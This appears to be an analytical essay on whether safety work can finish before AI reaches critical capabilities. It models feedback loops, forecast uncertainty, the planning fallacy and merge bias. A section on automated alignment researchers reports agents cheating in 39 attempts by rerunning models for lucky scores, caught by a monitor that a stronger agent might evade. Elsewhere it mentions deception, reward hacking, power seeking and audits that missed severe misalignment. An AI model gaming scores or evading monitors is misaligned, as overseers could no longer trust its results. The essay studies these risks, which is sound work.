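| Loop | Work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, this loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
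|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at chip companies and their equipment suppliers | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them, with robots | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold using energy on Earth |

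The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. When robots that can build more robots and factories double in number, their output also doubles, and any improvement in their design raises the return further. These chances of acceleration leave out anything people do to slow AI down, as Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also points out. Local opposition already stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

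Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because that work happens entirely on computers and AI companies have the data to train on. In one scenario it finds plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and the chip feedback loops drive later gains. In another, the software and chip-design feedback loops are too weak to speed up progress, so it starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only as robots build more factories.

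These scenarios leave very different amounts of time for safety work. A company could run the software loop in a few months on chips it already owns, with few outsiders aware of how far it had got. Acceleration through chip design would also involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so more governments could slow it down. New factories take years to build and are hard to hide.

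### How much calendar time acceleration removes

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, has built several simple models of the software loop. The most detailed is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Its result depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, on r, and on how far software is from its physical limits. The model starts from AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of progress at the recent pace into one year.

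Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers expected progress to become two to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their specific numbers and call their model an extremely basic, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Davidson's toy model, one of the methods Lifland and colleagues used to estimate when SAR will arrive, predicts superintelligence in about a year if the software loop can sustain its own acceleration. Forethought puts the chance of that at about 50%, so the one-year figure is of little use for the other half of cases.

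One can estimate the effect on the margin without choosing between these models. Let P be the number of years of progress, at the historical pace, that separate today's AI from the critical date. Let s be the acceleration factor today, and D the number of years the factor takes to double. After t years the factor is s × 2^(t/D). Adding up the progress from now until time T gives

progress = (s × D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

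Setting this equal to P and solving for T gives the calendar time:

T = D × log₂(1 + P × ln 2 ÷ (s × D))

If AI progress is now twice as fast as its historical pace and that speedup factor doubles every year, progress that would take four years at the historical pace takes T = log₂(1 + 4 × 0.693 ÷ 2), or about 1.25 years. It would take two years if the factor stayed at 2. These inputs are illustrative, although a factor of 2 is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

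If safety work speeds up only 1.3-fold, the 1.25 years allow about 1.6 years' worth of safety work at its old pace, instead of four. Suppose the necessary work takes 2.5 years at the old pace. Without any acceleration, it is ready 18 months before the critical date. With acceleration, it takes 23 months but the critical date arrives in 15, so it is ready 8 months too late. Safety work would have to go twice as fast as before to finish just in time.

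Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Factor today | Time for the factor to double | Calendar time for four years of progress | Years' worth of safety work in that time, at 1.3 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 year | 1.65 years | 2.1 |
| 2 | Never | 2 years | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.25 years | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.96 years | 1.2 |

If automated research speeds up progress by a constant factor of 2, four years of progress takes two years, and further doublings of that factor remove another six to twelve months. The doublings matter more over a longer stretch. Ten years of progress would take five years at a constant factor of 2, but only about 2.2 years if the factor doubled every year. Acceleration therefore shortens the remaining time most for people who think the critical date is far off.

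The formula describes the milder kind of growth that Ord identified, since the factor keeps doubling but never becomes infinite. If diminishing returns or a chip shortage weakened the loop, D would lengthen over time and the formula would give too short a time. If r stayed well above 1 and training runs became much shorter, D would shrink and the formula would give too long a time.

### Whether AI speeds up safety work as much

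But the same AI can also do safety research. If safety work sped up as much as AI progress in the example, by an average factor of about 3.2, four years' worth of it would fit into the 15 months. If it sped up fourfold, five years' worth would fit, so acceleration would improve the margin.

The reply is strong because a company could choose how much AI labour to put into safety. Thirty systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person do the work of about 900 people, so moving even a small share of them to safety research could multiply the amount of safety work being done. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that AI workers would be far easier to add than people, since a company could run as many copies as it could afford without searching for candidates. Some safety research may also need less computing power than capability research, in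 which case a chip shortage would slow it less.

But this labour helps most when people can use it for a long time, and a fast takeoff shortens that time. Forethought expects that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, people will have little time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence arrives. A fast takeoff would also weaken the strategies Forethought considers most promising, in which people use weaker, trusted AI to monitor and train stronger AI. The stronger AI could soon become too capable for the weaker one to check.

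Some safety work is also harder for AI to speed up than capability research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve first at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as making a training program run faster. They call this a narrow acceleration, and it need not spread to work that depends on judgment. A company can measure a program's speed directly, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has good goals or only behaves well during tests. If the AI doing the safety research is itself misaligned, people also have to check its results for sabotage. I-level estimates of the overall speed-up are therefore a poor guide to the speed-up in safety work. The 1.3 in the example is an assumption that measurements of safety research could replace.

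Laws and agreements between rivals are even slower, because people have to negotiate and approve them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always delegate such challenges to future AI. Better advice from AI might shorten the negotiations, but legislatures would still have to vote. The readiness date depends on the slowest necessary step, so making research ten times faster helps little if adoption takes as long as before.

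### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to measure how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any further growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They also find that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points when the effective computing power behind a model grows 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have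 to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point.

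But the average may understate the loop's current strength. Anthropic's staff reported most of the gain within seven months, so the latest points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which the company spends on chips. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

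Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, and eventually to improve itself without human help. But he thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway explosion unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

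Naam's evidence includes OpenAI data showing that its models complete only short research tasks alone. He adds that at Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. Neither fact rules out a strong loop, since AI can also speed up research by assisting people. Naam's range is plausible if productivity gains are modest. With the gains from METR's survey, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use would require a loop about three and a half to seven times stronger. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

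METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled did not end the disagreement. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI recently became so good at, because persistence turns up many easy gains. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), think experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show how well one can replace the other.

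A loop that cannot sustain itself still speeds up progress. Suppose each round returns a fraction k of the gain that started it. The gains then add up to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − k). A gain of 9% per point where 15% is necessary gives a k of 0.6, so progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would make it. Naam's estimate gives a k of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic requires a k of about 0.4, which is higher than Naam's estimate but well below the 1 at which the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate fits better with OpenAI's data, in which the rate of progress rose only slightly.

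A speed-up that levels off may reduce the margin almost as much as one that keeps growing. If the factor in the earlier example stays at 2, the critical date arrives in 24 months. The safety work still takes 23 months, so the margin is one month, compared with 18 at the historical pace.

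## How long the safety work takes

The examples so far used an invented number for the length of the safety work, and nobody has a measured one. Published views range from a year or two to decades. People disagree about how hard alignment is, and they also count different things. Some count only the research, while others count everything until developers use the results.

### The steps to readiness

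Researchers have to find alignment methods that work, then test them on systems similar to the dangerous ones. Developers have to secure their models, because a thief can run a stolen copy without any safeguards. Outsiders have to check developers' claims. Finally, every developer whose systems could be dangerous has to apply the alignment methods, by choice or because a government requires it.

Some of this work needs a near-critical model, meaning one similar enough to the dangerous systems for tests on it to be informative.

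| Step | What it waits for | What people can do before a near-critical model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Find methods | Failures that researchers can observe or anticipate | Most of the work on known failures, using weaker models |
| Test them on similar systems | A method and a near-critical model | Build the tests and rehearse them |
| Secure the models | Equipment, staff and procedures | Everything, and they should finish before training the model |
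| Outside check | Test results and access to the developer | Negotiate access and learn how the developer works |
| Apply the methods | Evidence that convinces developers, or a law | Pass laws and reach agreements |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that some of the research could not start earlier because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. Researchers may learn as much from next year's models, which could fail in ways that today's do not.

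Testing can also send researchers back to the first step, because each new problem they discover needs another round of fixing and testing. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

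Security has to come before training. Anthropic postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to make the model's weights harder to steal, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, can run the model. The blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date.

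Finding a safety method sooner doesn't make it ready sooner if the tests have to wait for a model. In an invented example, researchers need ten months to find a method, and the first near-critical model finishes training in month 12. Testing the method on that model takes three months, the outside check two and installation three, so the work is ready in month 20. It would still be ready in month 20 if researchers found the method in five months.

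The steps that need a near-critical model must fit between its arrival and the critical date, which limits the margin:

margin ≤ (critical date − arrival of the first near-critical model) − time for the steps that need it

With a critical date in month 24, the limit is 12 − 8 = 4 months. If faster AI progress cuts the gap between the model and the critical date from twelve months to six, the limit falls to 6 − 8 = −2 months, no matter how early the research began. The margin is smaller if the security work finishes last. Two months for the outside check may also be optimistic, since METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic mainly to find out how fast the company's progress was accelerating.

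### Published views of the time alignment needs

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small".

Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that getting the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown". He thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for using AI this way nebulous.

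Amodei bases his view on how much researchers can learn from current models and on his belief that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies and governments act. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time to improve operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough. He thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to raise safety standards. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

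Lifland bases his view on his assessment of the state of the research. He thinks, for instance, that the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped that a government deciding whether to block a model would have to make contested judgment calls. Both he and Amodei are estimating, because nobody has ever aligned a superintelligent system and so nobody knows how long it takes or how much of the work is already done.

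They may disagree less about the research than it seems, because "greatly reduce" is a lower standard than "very small". Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each extra year of alignment work halves it. Two years would bring it down to 5%, a great reduction, but getting it below 1% would take five. On these invented numbers, both the "year or two" and the "many years" are right. They still disagree about whether a modest delay can make the risk very small. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

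Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had in mind the even higher standard of a mature understanding of AI's risks. He contrasted AI with mature industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, and thought research could easily take decades to reach that standard. He therefore proposed that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. This would put some protection in place years sooner. But revising a safety measure after it fails works only if people notice the failure and can still correct it, and they could not correct a failure after the critical date.

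### The planning fallacy

People usually underestimate how long their projects will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. Someone who commits it is confident that a project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky also distinguished the inside view, a forecast made by working through the steps of the particular project, from the outside view, a forecast based on how long similar projects took.

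Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer asked each student when they expected to submit, when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

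| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The students took 64% longer than their best estimates, and about half missed even their worst-case dates. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted when the records ended two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did.

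In a second study, students predicted when they would finish schoolwork and chores that they planned to do within a week. They expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. On average they were 74% sure of meeting these predictions, but only 37% of them did. Later research found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, an article on making such predictions more realistic.

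To find out why this happens, Buehler and colleagues asked another group of students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 7% past projects, and 3% what might go wrong. When students explained why they had finished something late, they tended to blame temporary circumstances, which gave them a reason to ignore the delay the next time.

Large projects run late too. When the original estimate was made, the Sydney Opera House was expected to take about six years. It took 16, even though the builders scaled it down. Canada's transcontinental railway took 14 years instead of ten. These cases are famous, so they don't show how large the average overrun is, but Buehler and colleagues also cite a study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. They add that promoters sometimes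 give low estimates on purpose to win approval. AI companies that want to keep building have a similar incentive.

### Correcting estimates with past projects

Reference-class forecasting corrects for the planning fallacy by starting from the outside view, which means estimating how long a new project will take from how long similar past projects took. *Planning Fallacy* recommends ignoring whatever seems special about the new project, or asking an experienced outsider, and accepting the answer even if it sounds far too long. The method requires broadly similar past projects.

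If a team predicts that its safety work will take 20 months and overruns by as much as the thesis students did, the work takes about 33 months. If the critical date is in month 24, the team finishes about nine months late instead of four months early. An overrun of 20% would use up the four-month margin.

Buehler and colleagues tried a version of this correction in their fourth study, in which students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer tutorial. One group predicted an average of 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but was still too optimistic. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. This group's average prediction matched its average completion time of 7.0 days, but individual predictions were still off by about 1.9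 days, compared with 1.8 in the first group. The correction removed the bias but did not make individual forecasts more reliable, so a corrected readiness date still needs a wide range around it.

The thesis students' average overrun of 64% does not carry over directly to alignment. Many students had written theses before them, and everyone knew what a finished thesis looked like, but no finished project resembles aligning a superintelligence. The closest comparison may be unsolved scientific problems, some of which researchers solve quickly and some of which they never solve. An average overrun describes such problems badly, and it leaves out the ones that are never solved, just as the students' average leaves out the four who had not finished.

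In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues also found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Amodei's company does alignment research, so he is roughly in the position of the thesis students, while Lifland is closer to an observer. These findings are therefore a reason to lengthen Amodei's estimate and perhaps to shorten Lifland's, but a weak one in both cases, because the studies were about small tasks that people knew how to finish.

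Deadlines strongly affected when students finished. Of the students in the second study whose schoolwork had a deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. In the fourth study, students took 9.1 days to finish the tutorial when they had a two-week deadline and 4.3 days when they had one week. Some of the lateness therefore came from students using the time they had. Safety researchers might also work faster under pressure, but the students knew their deadlines, and nobody knows the critical date.

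Past projects are more useful for estimating how long the later steps will take, because companies have upgraded their security before, auditors have inspected complex organisations, and governments have put safety laws into force. Past projects help least with estimating research time, which AI may now be changing.

### What automated alignment researchers can do

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents tried to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users, power seeking and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the user wanted). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

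Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

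If an honesty score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, for example, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not see the test questions or an additional benchmark used to check whether a fix worked more generally.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

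Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. A more telling result is that the agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Another trial is more relevant to the steps that have to wait for near-critical models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received little alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. If this worked on near-critical models, developers could make some fixes in days, and the three months for testing in the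 earlier example might shrink considerably.

But the agents can only fix failures they can measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Anthropic's audits missed severe misalignment in its own models, and an agent using those audits to measure its progress would have had nothing to show that the misalignment needed fixing. People or AI systems have to discover such failures first, and nobody has shown how long that takes.

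Speed also depends on how quickly a failure appears. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may emerge only after an AI agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days for 150 attempts. More computing power would allow more attempts at once, but each round would still take three days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes sooner.

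The main tests used models with two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Nobody tested whether the fixes last through extensive further training. The models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points, although each drop was within the margin of error. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model hoping for a lucky score. A monitor caught these cases, but a more capable agent trying to avoid detection could be harder to catch.

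The study is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten the search for fixes to known, measurable failures. It weakens any estimate of "many years" that assumes this work will go at human speed. It has little bearing on Lifland's doubt, which is about how anyone would become highly confident that a superintelligent system is aligned.

### Audits under the Illinois law

AI can't bring forward a date set by law. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that makes the state the third, after California and New York, to regulate the safety of large AI developers. It goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the signing. Skadden notes that the delay gives developers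 time to set up their compliance programmes.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of its AI. Each year, they must also hire an auditor with no financial interest in them. A company that grows large enough later gets 90 days before its first audit is due.

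The audit checks whether a company complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. A company could pass with alignment methods that don't work, as long as it described them accurately and used them as promised. The outside check would therefore be incomplete even if the audit were perfectly timed.

Companies can let outsiders in before the law requires it, as Anthropic did with METR. For those that wait, the effect on the margin depends on whose forecast is right. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down, so a company could automate its AI research before it had to hire an auditor. If general AI arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median forecast, Illinois auditors will have had more than twenty years of practice.

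## Why subtracting one median from another can mislead

The earlier examples calculated margins by subtracting one date from another as if both were certain. Suppose a forecaster's median for the critical date is two years from now, meaning she thinks it equally likely to come before or after that, and her median for readiness is 18 months from now. Subtracting gives six months to spare, but she may hold both medians and still think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the safety work will come too late.

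### The chance that readiness comes first

To find that chance, she needs a probability distribution for each date. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice for durations because it rules out negative times and allows long overruns. She can specify it with two numbers, the median and the standard deviation of the logarithm, which sets the spread.

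In this invented example, the critical date has a median of 2 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The forecaster gives it a 10% chance of coming within about nine months and a 10% chance of coming after more than five and a half years. Readiness has a median of 1.5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which gives it a 10% chance of coming within about nine and a half months and a 10% chance of taking longer than about 2.8 years.

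The work is in time if the logarithm of the critical date is larger than the logarithm of the readiness date. If the two dates are independent, the difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve, so

chance of being in time = Φ(ln(2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ √(0.8² + 0.5²)) = Φ(0.305) ≈ 62%

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Subtracting the medians gives a margin of about six months, which is roughly the middle of the range, since the chance of having more than six months to spare is about 49%. But there is also a 38% chance that the margin is negative, meaning the critical date comes before the readiness date, and a 13% chance that it is positive but shorter than six months. Subtracting averages is more misleading here. The average critical date is about 2.75 years away and the average readiness date 1.7, which suggests more than a year to spare. A few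 very late critical dates pull the first average up, but they don't help if the actual date is early.

To be 90% sure of finishing in time, the forecaster would have to bring the median readiness date forward from 18 months away to about seven. Learning more about how long the work will take would help much less. Even if she knew it would take exactly 18 months, the chance of finishing in time would rise only to 64%, because most of her uncertainty is about the critical date.

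*Safety timelines*, a forum post by Apart Research, contains an early version of this calculation. At a meeting in London in 2022, fourteen people drew their forecasts of general AI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Very few had ever thought about the second date, and the group's forecasts for it ended in 2037. The post took 2037 as the median of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared random draws from it with draws from the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI. Alignment came first in 58.7% of the draws. The normal distribution also gives a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before 2022.

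### Merge bias

The 62% chance of finishing in time applies if the safety work is a single job. Suppose instead that three jobs have to finish: an alignment method, protection of the models against theft, and an agreement that binds the other developers. They run in parallel and independently, and each has the same distribution as before, with a median of 18 months. The chance that all three are done by a given day is the cube of the chance for one, so the median date for finishing all three is the day by which each has a 79% chance of being done (0.79³ is about 0.5). That day is 2.26 years away, three months after the median critical date, and the chance of finishing in time falls to about 44%.

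| Strands that must all finish | Median date for the last one | Chance that all finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 years | 62% |
| 2 | 1.97 years | 50% |
| 3 | 2.26 years | 44% |
| 5 | 2.64 years | 37% |

Project planners call this effect merge bias. It makes a project late even when every team has estimated its own work correctly, so it is separate from the planning fallacy. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and adding a third such test lowers the chance that all finish on time to 22%.

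GAO can multiply the chances because its deadline is fixed. Here, all three strands have the same uncertain critical date, so multiplying their 62% chances together gives a figure, 24%, that is too low. If that date comes late, all three will probably have enough time.

The literature on merge bias grew out of PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a scheduling method that the US Navy introduced in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile. A planner gives each activity an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and averages them with the most likely one counted four times. The planner adds up the averages along the longest path and takes the total as the expected length of the project. This ignores the other paths, any of which could turn out to be the longest.

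MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) studied the size and direction of PERT's errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. Two years later, *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* described a real project in which PERT would have led the manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. PERT's bias toward early finish dates is large when several parallel paths have similar expected lengths and wide ranges, as the three strands do. In a worked case with three identical paths, *Project schedule risk analysis* gets 17 days from the critical path method and 21 from PERT, but an average of 24 after accounting for the need to finish all three paths.

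Real projects can have far more than three paths. In the 2011 schedule for a US Coast Guard ship, 57 activities fed into one delivery milestone that was already five days behind. The managers had listed only one risk for the 3,920 remaining activities. If each of the 57 had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be on time was only 56%.

Merge bias is weaker if the strands tend to be late together, for example because they depend on the same staff. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of their finishing times, the chance that all three strands finish in time is about 50% instead of 44%. Merge bias also applies only when every strand is necessary. If the three were alternative alignment methods and any one would be enough, the chance of having at least one in time would be about 79%. A forecaster therefore has to decide which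 parts of the safety work are necessary and which are substitutes before she can draw conclusions from the number of strands.

### When the two dates depend on each other

A commenter on *Safety timelines* objected that it sampled the two dates independently, when they are very unlikely to be independent. The reply conceded that many dynamics could link the dates and that the calculation was only an illustration.

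With a single strand again, let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of the two dates. The denominator in the formula becomes √(0.8² + 0.5² − 2ρ × 0.8 × 0.5), which gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance of being in time | Chance that the work takes more than twice the time available |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 66% | 8% |
| 0 | 62% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 60% | 19% |

AI that speeds up both AI development and safety work would make the correlation positive, because the better AI is at research, the sooner both the critical date and the end of the safety work would come. With a correlation of +0.5, learning that the critical date is one year away instead of two would lower the forecaster's median for readiness from 18 months to about 14.5.

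Racing would make the correlation between the critical date and readiness negative. Developers who fear losing to a rival bring the critical date forward, and they may also cut tests short, move safety staff to other projects, or change their systems so fast that researchers have to redo their work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if safety research already lags behind capabilities, past trends give little confidence that it could succeed with less labour. With a correlation of −0.5, the same news about the critical date would move the median for readiness from 18 months to about 22.

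Both mechanisms could operate at once, so the sign is uncertain. It changes the chance of being in time by only a few percentage points, much less than the two extra strands did. It matters more for how late the work could be. The chance of missing by a factor of two more than doubles between the top and bottom rows of the table.

A positive correlation raises the chance of being in time here because the median readiness date comes first, and dates that move together tend to keep their order. If readiness had the later median, at 2.5 years, a correlation of +0.5 would lower the chance from 41% to 37%. Correlation describes only the uncertainty around the medians, so a forecaster who expects a race should also move the medians, which could lower the chance by far more than the few points in the table.

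### Letting alignment and catastrophe arrive in any order

Subtracting medians can also make the outlook seem worse than it is. If the median critical date is 2 years away and the median readiness date is 2.5 years away, the margin comes out at minus six months, yet the work would still be ready in time in 41% of cases.

An entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy found this effect in a widely used estimate of AI risk. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, from the invention of advanced AI to a catastrophe. In such a model, alignment either works or fails, and the order of events doesn't matter. The contest entry, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, kept the steps but gave each one a duration and allowed alignment to be solved before or after a catastrophe.

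In the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median for alignment was 2060, which suggests that alignment comes a few years too late. But about a fifth of the answers put alignment first, and among respondents who thought alignment could be solved within a century, 65% expected it to come before a catastrophe. When the model drew dates from the survey thousands of times and recorded which event came first, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

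Part of this reduction comes from runs in which AI caused no catastrophe because a nuclear war, a pandemic or a totalitarian takeover came first. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes the whole risk. If alignment required several strands of work to finish, merge bias would push the estimate back up.

The effect also depends on long timelines. In the model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because alignment has more time to catch up. The author warns that the any-order structure matters much less to people who expect a catastrophe soon, so someone with a median critical date two years away should not reduce her estimate by a third. The essay better supports its more general claim that people who estimate AI risk argue a lot about the probabilities and too little about how a model combines them.

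### The delay in noticing

So far, the forecaster has measured both dates from today, which assumes she knows how capable AI is today, but outsiders usually find out late. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, the public learns what a system can do when the company releases it or shortly after, and it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems the same way. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that companies seem to have used internally before the public could.

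Suppose the forecaster got her two-year median by extending the trend in released models, but the best internal model is four months ahead of that trend. The median critical date is then 20 months away, and her margin shrinks from six months to two. With the same spread, the chance of finishing one strand in time falls from 62% to 54%, and the chance of finishing three falls from 44% to 36%. If her forecast already allows for internal models, as those based on METR's November assessment of Anthropic do, subtracting the four months would count that lead twice.

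The delay before companies release their models publicly could get longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One thought a company would keep its large model internal and use it to train the cheaper models it sells.

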